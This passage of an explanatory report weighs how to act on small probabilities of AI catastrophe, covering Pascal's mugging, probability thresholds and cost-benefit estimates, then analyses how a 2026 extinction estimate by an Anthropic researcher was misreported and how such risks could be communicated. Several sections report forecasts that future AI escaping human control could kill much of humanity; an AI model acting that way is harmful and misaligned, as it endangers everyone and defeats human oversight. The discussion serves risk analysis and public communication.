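Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. Jones adds a modest allowance for them, equivalent to one future population as large as today's. He values a newborn's life at twice that of a 40-year-old, who has about half as many years left to live, so the allowance triples what is at stake. In his model, this raises the best level of spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.

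Philosophers such as Toby Ord and William MacAskill have argued that trillions of future people could be at stake. The 2022 superforecasters gave AI a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction by 2030, an expected loss of 8,300 people now alive. If a trillion people would otherwise live in the future, the expected loss rises by a million lives. Counting future people adds much less to the expected loss from a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, because the survivors could have descendants.

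Totals this large depend almost entirely on guesses about the distant future. In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson argues that the expected value of humanity's future may not even be defined. For some probability distributions, extreme outcomes are likely enough that the average never converges to any number. Someone who ranked actions only by expected value could then never rank one above another.

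Jones avoids this problem by leaving future people out of his main version. He notes that Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can support large spending to prevent catastrophes.

### Pascal's Mugging

Expected-value reasoning can lead to absurd choices if a large enough loss can make up for any probability, however small. Bostrom (2009) illustrates this with a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging*, a name Eliezer Yudkowsky had given the problem two years earlier.

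A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times the money in it the next day. Pascal thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the mugger will keep his word. The mugger raises his offer to 2,000 times the money, but Pascal finds that promise even harder to believe because the man probably doesn't have that much.

The mugger then claims to have magic powers. Pascal puts the chance that the man has such powers and will use them to keep any promise, however generous, at one in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal would give up one day for an expected gain of 100. He wants to maximise his expected number of happy days and sees no flaw in the calculation, so he hands over the wallet.

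Pascal's earlier answer about the money contains a partial defence. If the probability that the mugger will keep his promise falls faster than the promised reward grows, a bigger promise doesn't help the mugger. Pascal gives up this defence when he assigns the same probability to every promise, because the mugger can then choose a reward large enough to outweigh the low probability.

Philosophers call the view behind Pascal's choice fanaticism. It holds that any guaranteed good is worse than some gamble offering a tiny chance of something enormous. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* objects that a fanatic would have to spend all their effort chasing tiny chances of infinite value, since nobody can be completely sure that infinite value is impossible. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint, and the argument relies not on magic but on the minute chance that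 an everyday action affects the long-term future of humanity.

A 1% or 0.08% chance of catastrophe is far larger than one in 10 quadrillion. People routinely insure against risks as likely as these, and the expected deaths are large even counting only people now alive. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares work on such risks to voting, where each person has little chance of changing the result. The comparison with the mugging is fairer when someone starts from a one-in-a-million risk, assumes a policy would reduce it slightly, and relies on trillions of future lives to make the expected benefit large.

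### Ignoring very small probabilities

One way to refuse the mugger is to treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. The French naturalist Buffon proposed this in a 1777 essay, translated into English in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'* (Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca, 2010). Mortality tables gave a 56-year-old man about a one in 10,000 chance of dying within 24 hours, yet healthy men of that age do not worry about it. Since people fear death more than anything else, Buffon concluded that no chance that small should affect anyone.

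The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli replied that the tables include people who are already ill. A healthy man's risk is lower, so he thought the argument supported a figure of one in 100,000. Gibbon, in *Memoirs of My Life and Writings*, objected that people are calm about the chance of dying today because they don't think about it. He asked whether anyone would be at ease if their name were one of 10,000 in a public lottery to choose someone for immediate death.

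In 2019 the philosopher Bradley Monton defended a far lower threshold, 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, or one in two quadrillion. The approach is called Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested ignoring small probabilities before Buffon did.

| Forecast for 2030 | Compared with Buffon's threshold | Compared with Daniel Bernoulli's | Compared with Monton's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (catastrophe, rapid progress) | 100 times as high | 1,000 times | 20 trillion times |
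| 0.08% (catastrophe, slow progress) | 8 times | 80 times | 1.6 trillion times |
| 0.0001% (extinction, 2022 superforecasters) | A hundredth | A tenth | 2 billion times |

Only the extinction forecast falls below any of the thresholds, but this result depends on the period over which the risk is measured. Buffon based his threshold on the risk in a single day. A 1% chance spread evenly over the 4.5 years between the survey and the end of 2030 is about one in 164,000 a day, which is below both Buffon's threshold and Bernoulli's. Someone who applied either threshold each day would therefore ignore the danger for the whole 4.5 years.

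Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, generalizes this objection. People who ignore small probabilities will act differently depending on how someone describes the possibilities. They will also be indifferent between two risks below their threshold, even if one is much more likely or would be far worse. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that any precise version of the approach either leads back to fanaticism or produces circular preferences, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

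Supporters of a threshold also need to decide which probability to compare with it. If a policy lowers the risk from 1% to 0.999%, the probability of catastrophe is well above Buffon's threshold, but the chance that the policy prevents it is only one in 100,000, which is below the threshold. According to a summary of *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, Petra Kosonen rejects the argument that people should ignore existential risks because their own chance of preventing one is so low. A good reason to reject it is that a hundred such policies could together remove a tenth of the risk, but governments would adopt none of them if each ignored its own small contribution.

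Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* gives a different reason for treating some tiny probabilities as zero: the evidence for them can be very poor. This reasoning doesn't require one cutoff for every problem. It applies more to the one-in-a-million forecast than to the panel's 1%, although the evidence for both is weak.

### Wilkinson's defence of expected value

Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2020) accepts that fanaticism is counterintuitive but argues that the alternatives are worse. Harris's *Summary* of the paper illustrates one of its arguments with a series of trades. You start with one unit of value for certain. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten billion and lowers the chance of winning it by 0.00001 percentage points. Every trade looks like a good deal, but after 9,999,999 of them you have only a 0.00001% chance of an enormous prize. To reject that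 final gamble, you must either refuse at least one trade that looks clearly good or accept that a series of improvements can leave you worse off.

Ignoring chances below a threshold creates another problem: it can lead someone to prefer a tiny benefit with a probability just above the threshold to a vast benefit with a probability just below it. Their decision could then depend on a difference in probability far too small for anyone to estimate.

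Another option is to cap how much value can count, so that extra lives add less and less as the total nears the cap. But then the right choice today depends on how much value already exists, so someone deciding how to reduce a present danger might first need to know how many people lived in ancient Egypt and how well their lives went. Wilkinson defends this argument against later objections in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

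These arguments show that rejecting fanaticism has unwelcome implications, but it doesn't follow that anyone should pay the mugger, because the probability that he would keep his promise could still be far lower than Pascal said. A decision about AI also doesn't have to wait for philosophers to settle the question, because ordinary expected-value reasoning and Monton's threshold lead to the same calculation for risks between 0.08% and 1%.

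### The case against costly action

The best objection to costly action is that slowing AI could also lead to deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the panel's next survey, from June and July 2026. The median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow. Experts also expect US life expectancy in 2100 to reach 95 years with rapid progress and 85 with slow.

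In its earlier survey, the panel put the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2100 at 10% with rapid progress and 2% with slow progress. That eight-point difference means at least 66 million more expected deaths with rapid progress. But if the gap between the two scenarios in deaths from the three diseases grows steadily from 2030 to 2050 and then stays constant, rapid progress would prevent about 69 million deaths by 2100. That would roughly offset the minimum expected deaths from catastrophe, before counting any progress against cancer or heart disease.

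This comparison is rough, and it leaves out people who would never be born if the catastrophe were extinction. Many forecasters also doubted that new treatments would reduce deaths from the three diseases soon, because the main obstacles are poverty and weak health systems. The median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 if progress is rapid, more than double the recent rate, but forecasters expect global life satisfaction to stay almost flat.

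Slowing AI may also delay its benefits rather than eliminate them. If a one-year delay in the rapid scenario postponed the health gains by a year, about 1.15 million more people would die from the three diseases. Lowering the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.14 percentage points would offset those deaths. That reduction is about a seventh of the panel's 1% risk by 2030, or 3% of its 5% risk by 2050.

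Some people might accept a much larger risk in return for AI's benefits. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) considers AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a one-time chance of killing everyone. Someone who gains equally from every doubling of income would accept a 33% risk. People whose gains diminish faster would accept 2% or less, because they value a longer life more than extra consumption. But if AI also halved death rates, even fairly cautious people would accept about 25%, since dying of cancer is as bad for them as dying because of AI. These calculations treat humanity as one person who agrees to the gamble, but in practice a few companies and governments would choose for everyone.

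A costly policy can also create new dangers. Suppose strict rules in one country lower the chance of an accident there by 0.2 percentage points, but add 0.3 points of risk by moving development to less careful companies abroad. The rules would then increase expected deaths. As Jones notes, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggest that faster growth may be safer if people now have technology advanced enough to create high risks but are not yet rich enough to spend sufficiently on reducing them. Growth would shorten that dangerous period. For AI, faster growth helps only if the ability to control the technology improves quickly too.

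Other causes compete for the same money. Harris's summary uses the example of a £1,500 donation for mosquito nets that will probably save a life. A $10 billion AI safety programme that removed 1% of the experts' 0.3% risk would prevent about 25,000 expected deaths, at $400,000 each. That is good value by the US standard of $10 million per life, but poor value compared with the nets. If the risk were 1% and the programme removed a tenth of it, the cost would fall to about $12,000 per expected death.

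Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about the probabilities apply even more strongly when those probabilities are multiplied by other uncertain estimates. If the 0.3% could be five times too high or too low, and the policy's effect ten times too high or too low, the cost per death prevented could be up to 50 times higher or lower than calculated. The calculation can still show which assumption matters most, but it can't settle a close decision.

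### Cheap measures and the value of waiting

Some measures are cheap enough that the exact probability hardly matters. The table compares two possible costs of a measure assumed to remove 1% of the risk of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity.

| Chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths prevented | Cost per death at $1 billion | Cost per death at $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83,000 | $12,000 | $1.2 million |
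| 0.3% | 24,900 | $40,000 | $4 million |
| 0.08% | 6,640 | $150,000 | $15 million |
| 0.01% | 830 | $1.2 million | $120 million |

At $10 million per life, the $1 billion measure is worth its cost in every row, although the highest probability is a hundred times the lowest. The $100 billion measure is worth its cost only in the top two rows. Poorer countries use lower values of life, so a measure would have to prevent more deaths for the same money. A cheap measure can also fail if it barely reduces the risk. At the same price, one that removed 0.01% of the risk instead of 1% would cost a hundred times as much per death prevented.

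Testing AI systems before release, reporting incidents and screening orders of genetic material for dangerous sequences are plausible cheap measures. Better detection of epidemics would save lives even if AI never contributed to one, so its value depends even less on the forecasts.

Irreversible harm gives a government another reason to act before the probability is clear. Jones cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, which shows that it can be best to delay adopting a transformative technology if its costs are irreversible. A simple example shows why. Suppose a new AI system has a 95% chance of being safe, in which case it brings benefits worth 100, and a 5% chance of doing permanent harm worth 1,000. Releasing it now has an expected value of

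0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45

The expected value is positive, so releasing the system looks better than banning it. But suppose a year of tests would show for certain whether it is safe, while the delay reduced the benefits to 90. The developer would then release it only if it were safe, and the expected value of waiting would be 0.95 × 90, or 85.5. If the harm were reversible and amounted to only 50 before someone switched the system off, releasing it immediately would be worth 92.5, which is better than waiting.

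Waiting for test results helps only if the tests provide useful information. Otherwise, it just lowers the value of a safe release. Some information also comes from using a system, so a long delay could postpone that evidence as well as the danger. Delay, too, is partly irreversible, because people who would have lived longer with earlier medical advances cannot get those years back.

Evidence about AI is unlikely to arrive as predictably as evidence about the asteroid 2024 YR4 did. A pause in AI development is therefore easier to defend if it comes with specific tests, and if developers and governments agree beforehand which results would end the pause.

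## How should a small chance of catastrophe be explained to the public?

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, he warned on X that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the post had over 150 million views. Evan Hubinger replied with an estimate, ">10% within the next decade". According to Axios, millions of people then learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the chance of human extinction. Many of them saw the estimate in a headline or short clip, some of which had the wrong date or speaker.

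### How the warning spread

On September 9, the BBC presenter Victoria Derbyshire asked Geoffrey Hinton whether he agreed with Hubinger's figure. He said 10% did not seem unreasonable. When she repeated his answer, he said "Yes", and she replied "Wow… oh my God". NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) reproduces the BBC's post of the clip, which opens with that exchange rather than with Hinton's caveat that nobody knows how to estimate the chance.

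A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), adds that Hinton thought it would be silly to put the chance at only 1%. This is hard to reconcile with his caveat that he doesn't know how to estimate the probability, which leaves him little basis for ruling out 1%. According to Axios, he had told CNN a month earlier that anyone who gives such figures is "just making a wild guess".

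Critics objected to the number, the motives behind it, and the attention it draws away from current harms. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argued that most non-technical people take "10%" from a senior safety researcher as an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such an event. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the UN on AI, told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" by companies about to sell shares, according to PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026). Shendruk argued that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI is already doing, such as deepfake scams.

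In 2025, Hoes and Gilardi published three survey experiments testing whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms. Some of the 10,800 participants read headlines about AI and extinction. The headlines made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. The experiments measured attitudes, so they don't show whether legislators with limited time would neglect one problem for the other.

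American politicians reacted within days. Senator Ted Cruz said the thread reminded him of asking Elon Musk for the odds that AI destroys humanity. Musk answered 10–20%, and Cruz recalled thinking "holy crap", according to International Business Times Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026). Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'* reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar used the warnings to argue for a ban on superintelligence. President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction and was more worried about losing to China, according to The Indian Express' *US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn of extinction*.

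### Lost qualifications

Coxon and Hubinger both used the word "decade", which made their deadlines easy to confuse. Shendruk changed Hubinger's ten years to "by 2030", which more than doubles the implied risk before 2031 if the yearly risk is constant. TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka şirketi Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon'un istifası yankı uyandırdı* (2026) wrongly lengthened Coxon's deadline to ten years. The CNN story on Scripps News begins with "within the decade", which could mean by the end of the decade or within ten years.

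Other versions changed the speaker or the claim. 凤凰网 attributed Hubinger's estimate to Coxon. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, omits "more than" from the headline and adds a condition to the summary, "without proper safeguards", that was not in Hubinger's post. Axios reduced the estimate to a "non-zero chance", which could also describe a chance of one in a trillion.

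A headline can mislead even when it quotes someone exactly. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* can be read as a chance of more than 10% that AI becomes *able* to kill everyone, which is less alarming than the same chance that it does. The ambiguity comes from Hubinger, the researcher, who wrote that AI "could" kill all humans and then put "it" at more than 10%.

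Hubinger put his most important qualification in a separate post, where he wrote that "the risk from present models is low" and that he was worried about superintelligence, which might arise once AI systems improve themselves. Gaydio and PinkNews reported this. Financial Express also explained that he was speaking for himself and that Anthropic had made no official forecast. But Axios' article on the uproar, NDTV Profit's story about Hinton and the CNN story all gave the 10% without mentioning present models. Anyone who shared only Hubinger's first post left the qualification out too. He could have prevented some of these omissions by putting the estimate and the qualification in the same sentence.

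### Why people panic about small risks, or dismiss them

Accurate reporting would not have solved the whole problem, because people don't treat a 1% chance as a hundredth of a certainty. In 1992, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 25 graduate students to choose between gambles and fixed sums of money. From the choices they worked out how much weight a probability p carries in a decision. For losses, the formula is

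w(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

| Stated chance of a loss | Weight in the decision |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0% |
| 2% | 6.2% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 99% | 94.5% |

A 1% chance of a loss therefore counts about four times as much as it should. The students knew the chance was 1%, so they gave it too much weight in their choices but did not overestimate it. The formula also implies that people will pay more to eliminate a 1% risk than to halve a 2% risk, because the first lowers the weight by 4 points and the second by only 2.2. This is awkward for AI policy, since no realistic measure is guaranteed to reduce the risk to zero.

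The experiment used no probabilities between zero and 1%, so it can't show how people weigh the expert panel's 0.3%. Kahneman and Tversky had suggested in 1979 that people either ignore very unlikely events or give them too much weight. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey found both responses in 1993, in a laboratory experiment where people bid for insurance against losing money. At a 1% chance of loss, some people bid nothing, and others bid far more than the expected loss.

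Strong emotion makes people less sensitive to the number itself. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of a painful but harmless electric shock, or a chance of losing $20. The median answers were:

| Outcome to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The amount people would pay to avoid the loss rose eighteenfold, but the amount they would pay to avoid the shock rose by less than half. The shocks were imaginary, and a shock is much easier to picture than the end of humanity, so the result may not carry over to extinction. If it does, readers may feel much the same about a 0.3%, 1% or 10% chance, even though the differences matter a great deal for policy.

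People give a rare loss less weight when they learn the odds from experience than when they read them. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) offered students a choice between a certain loss of 3 units and a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with only 28% of those who had to learn the odds by pressing buttons on a screen and seeing what came up.

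The second group pressed the buttons about 15 times in total. Someone who tries the risky option seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the large loss (0.9 to the seventh power), so many of these students had no reason to think the risky option was dangerous.

People who use a chatbot every day without harm are in a similar position, except that their experience is with current AI and Hubinger's estimate is about future AI. A vivid headline could frighten the same person in September, and by December they could have stopped thinking about the danger without having learned anything new about the risk.

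### Choosing a format for the number

The expert panel's 0.3% can take several forms:

| Format | The panel's estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 0.3% | Readers may round it to zero or misread it as 3% |
| "1 in X" | About 1 in 330 | A larger number means a smaller risk |
| Fixed denominator | 3 in 1,000 | It suggests that someone has counted cases |
| Comparison | Slightly less likely than eight heads in a row | The choice of comparison can sway the reader |
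| Word | "Exceptionally unlikely" | It covers a huge range of probabilities |

"1 in X" is the weakest numerical format for comparing risks. Cuite and colleagues (2008) asked more than 16,000 visitors to a health website to do simple calculations with risks. The visitors did about equally well with percentages and with frequencies such as "5 in 1,000", and worse with "1 in X".

Frequencies should all have the same denominator, because people pay too much attention to the numerator. In a 1997 study by Yamagishi, people rated a disease that kills 1,286 out of 10,000 as more dangerous than one that kills 24.14 out of 100, although the second is almost twice as deadly.

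The evidence is mixed on whether frequencies are the easiest format to understand, although psychologists long recommended them for that reason. Woloshin and Schwartz (2011) tested several formats on nearly 3,000 American adults, who read about the benefits and side effects of drugs. The readers understood percentages slightly better than frequencies per 1,000.

A risk also feels more threatening when it is stated as a frequency rather than a percentage. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) asked clinicians whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. When told that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit a violent act, 41% of clinicians refused. When told that similar patients had a 20% chance of doing so, only 21% refused. The first wording probably makes people picture the 20 violent patients. There are no similar cases to count for AI, so a writer who uses "3 in 1,000" should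 add that the figure is a judgement.

People may learn almost nothing about a very small risk from a number alone. Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) told different groups of people that a chemical plant had a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million, and the groups rated its danger about the same. People distinguished between the risks only when the researchers added detailed comparisons with more familiar dangers. But comparisons can also distort people's estimates. When the 2022 tournament's organisers gave members of the public odds alongside examples such as death by lightning, their estimates of the chance of extinction fell by a factor of hundreds of thousands. Comparing a risk to something with a similar probability, such as a run of heads in coin tosses, is less likely to suggest that the risk is negligible.

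### Why words alone are not enough

Some people describe the risk in words instead of numbers. Paul Christiano wrote of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI "in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). This avoids the false precision that Gold objects to, but one reader may take it to mean 1% and another 30%.

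The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, deals with this by giving its words fixed meanings. Three of its terms cover most forecasts of AI catastrophe:

| IPCC term | Probability | AI forecasts in this range |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Hubinger's, if "more than 10%" means less than a third |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | The expert panel's 1%, assuming rapid progress |
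| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | The panel's 0.3%; the 2022 superforecasters' 0.01% |

The ranges on the IPCC's likelihood scale overlap, so a 1% chance that a tenth of humanity dies is "very unlikely" and also just within "exceptionally unlikely". "Very unlikely" is accurate, but people also say it about things they don't intend to worry about. "Exceptionally unlikely" describes two groups' estimates of the same event even though they differ thirtyfold. The IPCC's latest full assessment also discusses "low-likelihood, high-impact" outcomes, a phrase that at least mentions the size of the harm along with its probability.

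Readers don't follow the scale even when they have it in front of them. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) showed 223 people sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probabilities the sentences were meant to convey. The answers were much closer to 50% than the official meanings, too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely". In 2014, Budescu and colleagues found the same pattern in 24 countries and 17 languages. Printing the numerical range beside each term reduced the error but did not remove it.

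Wording can also affect a decision without changing the probability people have in mind. Teigen and Brun (1999) told some people that there was "some possibility" a treatment would help and others that its success was "quite uncertain". People understand these phrases as roughly the same probability, yet most of the first group recommended the treatment and only about a third of the second did. "There is some chance of catastrophe" and "catastrophe is very unlikely" could likewise lead readers to different decisions. If the writer also gives the number, readers can at least see that both phrases describe the same 1% chance.

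### Lessons from asteroid warnings

The scientists who dealt with asteroid 2024 YR4 had to explain an impact probability that rose to 3.1% and then fell almost to zero within a week. Borzych judges the messaging a success overall, because NASA and ESA released accurate information openly and gave consistent explanations. Journalists often asked why the probability kept changing, and the scientists' answers helped them understand.

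There were also mistakes. A newspaper redrew an amateur's fairly accurate map of where the asteroid might land, adding several countries, and smaller papers copied the error. NASA had decided not to publish its own map, which made the false one harder to check. NASA's staff also needed their superiors' approval for summaries of data that was already public, and ESA's earlier releases led a few outlets to think NASA was not involved. Borzych's suggestions include approving a list of basic facts in advance, such as the current probability and when astronomers can next observe the object.

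Hirabayashi (2025), in *How do scientists calculate the probability that an asteroid could hit Earth?*, recalls that his students and colleagues had the right figures but were unsure what they meant. He suggests that scientists could wait for more data before giving a probability, or develop better measures of the threat. Waiting is risky when the data is public, because someone else will publish the number first. For AI, forecasters also can't promise that better data will arrive.

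The Torino scale for asteroid impacts shows how much wording matters. The original 1999 version labelled levels 2 to 4 "Events meriting concern". In 2005, a few months after Apophis reached level 4, astronomers changed this to "Meriting attention by astronomers" without changing how the levels are calculated. They added that new observations will most likely return the asteroid to level 0. At levels 3 and 4, the public and officials should also pay attention if the possible impact is less than ten years away. The new wording explains who needs to act and what will probably happen next, which Hubinger's post left out.

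### False reassurance at L'Aquila

Trying to prevent panic can be more dangerous than causing it. In early 2009, small earthquakes shook the Italian city of L'Aquila for months. Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, frightened many residents by claiming he could predict a large one from radon gas. On March 31, the government's expert commission on major risks met in the city, partly to calm people.

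Before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the civil protection agency, said in a television interview that scientists had told him there was no danger because the small earthquakes were releasing energy. He agreed when the interviewer suggested that people should have a glass of wine. He was wrong about the science, because small earthquakes release far too little energy to prevent a large one. A series of them makes a large one more likely, although the chance on any given day is still low. In the meeting, the seismologist Enzo Boschi called a large earthquake unlikely but said nobody could rule it out.

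On April 6, an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed 309 people. Many families in the area traditionally spent the night outdoors after a tremor. Relatives of the dead told the court that some of the victims had stayed inside after two more shocks that night because officials had reassured them.

In October 2012, a court convicted De Bernardinis and six experts of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Scientists around the world protested that nobody can predict earthquakes, but the prosecution had accused the seven of assessing the risk carelessly and giving false comfort. In November 2014, an appeal court acquitted the six experts and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later.

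Boschi and De Bernardinis were describing the same low probability, but only Boschi gave residents a reason to stay careful. Giuliani's method had no sound scientific basis, but in their eagerness to correct his exaggerated warning, officials told residents there was no danger. People who think Hubinger's 10% is far too high could make the same mistake. They can say that the estimate has little evidence behind it, but that doesn't justify telling the public there is nothing to worry about.

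### When the date passes and nothing happens

If no catastrophe has happened by January 2031, many people will conclude that the warnings of 2026 were wrong. A false alarm can do serious harm. In 1976, a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of swine flu, and US officials feared a pandemic like the one in 1918. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people. No pandemic came, and officials stopped the programme in December after some of those vaccinated developed a rare form of paralysis. In their 1978 study, Neustadt and Fineberg reported that experts had privately put the chance of a pandemic at roughly 2% to 20%. The public never heard those figures, so people could not know that the experts had always thought a pandemic unlikely.

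Researchers disagree about how much false alarms weaken later warnings. Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes kill and injure more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of past warnings had been false. Dow and Cutter (1998) found that needless evacuation orders had little effect on whether residents of the Carolinas left before the next hurricane. People receive enough tornado and hurricane warnings to learn from them, but AI warnings may become known for a single predicted date. If that date passes without a catastrophe, the public could become much less willing to believe later warnings.

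Giving people the probability seems to help. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had people decide whether to salt roads, using forecasts with different rates of false alarms. More false alarms made people trust the advice less and follow it less often. Adding the probability of freezing improved trust and decisions, perhaps because people could see that a warm night did not make the forecast wrong.

If 2030 passes without an AI catastrophe, that does not make a 1% forecast wrong, because the forecaster expected no catastrophe. Someone who said that AI *will* kill everyone by 2030 would be wrong, and a 90% forecast would be in serious doubt. Misquoting a forecast's deadline makes unfair judgments more likely. Readers who think Hubinger said 2030 will count him as wrong when well over half of his ten-year period remains.

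If only a catastrophe could count against a forecast, the public has no reason to take it on trust. Heidy Khlaaf's demand for claims that someone can disprove is fair. Forecasters can partly meet it by publishing predictions that others can check within a year or two, such as which dangerous abilities AI systems will have by then. They can also say at the start that the most likely outcome is no catastrophe, because this will sound like an excuse if they wait until 2031 to say it.

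### Rewriting a poor statement

This invented sentence combines several errors from the coverage in September: "Experts say there is a 10% chance that AI will kill us all by 2030." It attributes one person's view to experts in general, drops "more than", makes the deadline almost six years earlier, and leaves out which AI systems worried him.

A headline has room for the source of the estimate, the outcome and the date: "Anthropic researcher sees more than 10% chance that future AI kills everyone by 2036". A full statement should also include how other estimates differ. In a series of experiments, van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that a numerical range reduced people's trust in a figure only slightly, while a vague verbal warning that the figure was uncertain reduced it more. Writers who leave out a range for fear of seeming unsure therefore probably gain little trust by doing so.

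People also need to know what anyone is doing about the danger. Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, according to CBS News, although Anthropic did not share its own latest model with testers outside the United States. In the US Senate, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar are writing a bill that would cover catastrophic risks, as The Indian Express reported. With these additions, the statement might read:

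> Evan Hubinger, who leads AI safety research at Anthropic, believes there is a more than 10% chance that AI will kill everyone by September 2036. This is his personal view. He considers the risk from today's models low but worries about future systems that can improve themselves. In mid-2026, a panel of AI experts gave much lower estimates for a less extreme disaster, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by the end of 2030. Their middle estimate was 3 in 1,000, with about 1 in 1,000 if AI progress is slow and 10 in 1,000 if it is rapid. On those figures, the disaster will most probably not happen by then. All these numbers are judgements, and the real risk could be several times higher or lower. Britain tests some new AI models before release, and US senators are drafting a law on catastrophic risks. Hubinger says that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for making superintelligent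 AI safe.
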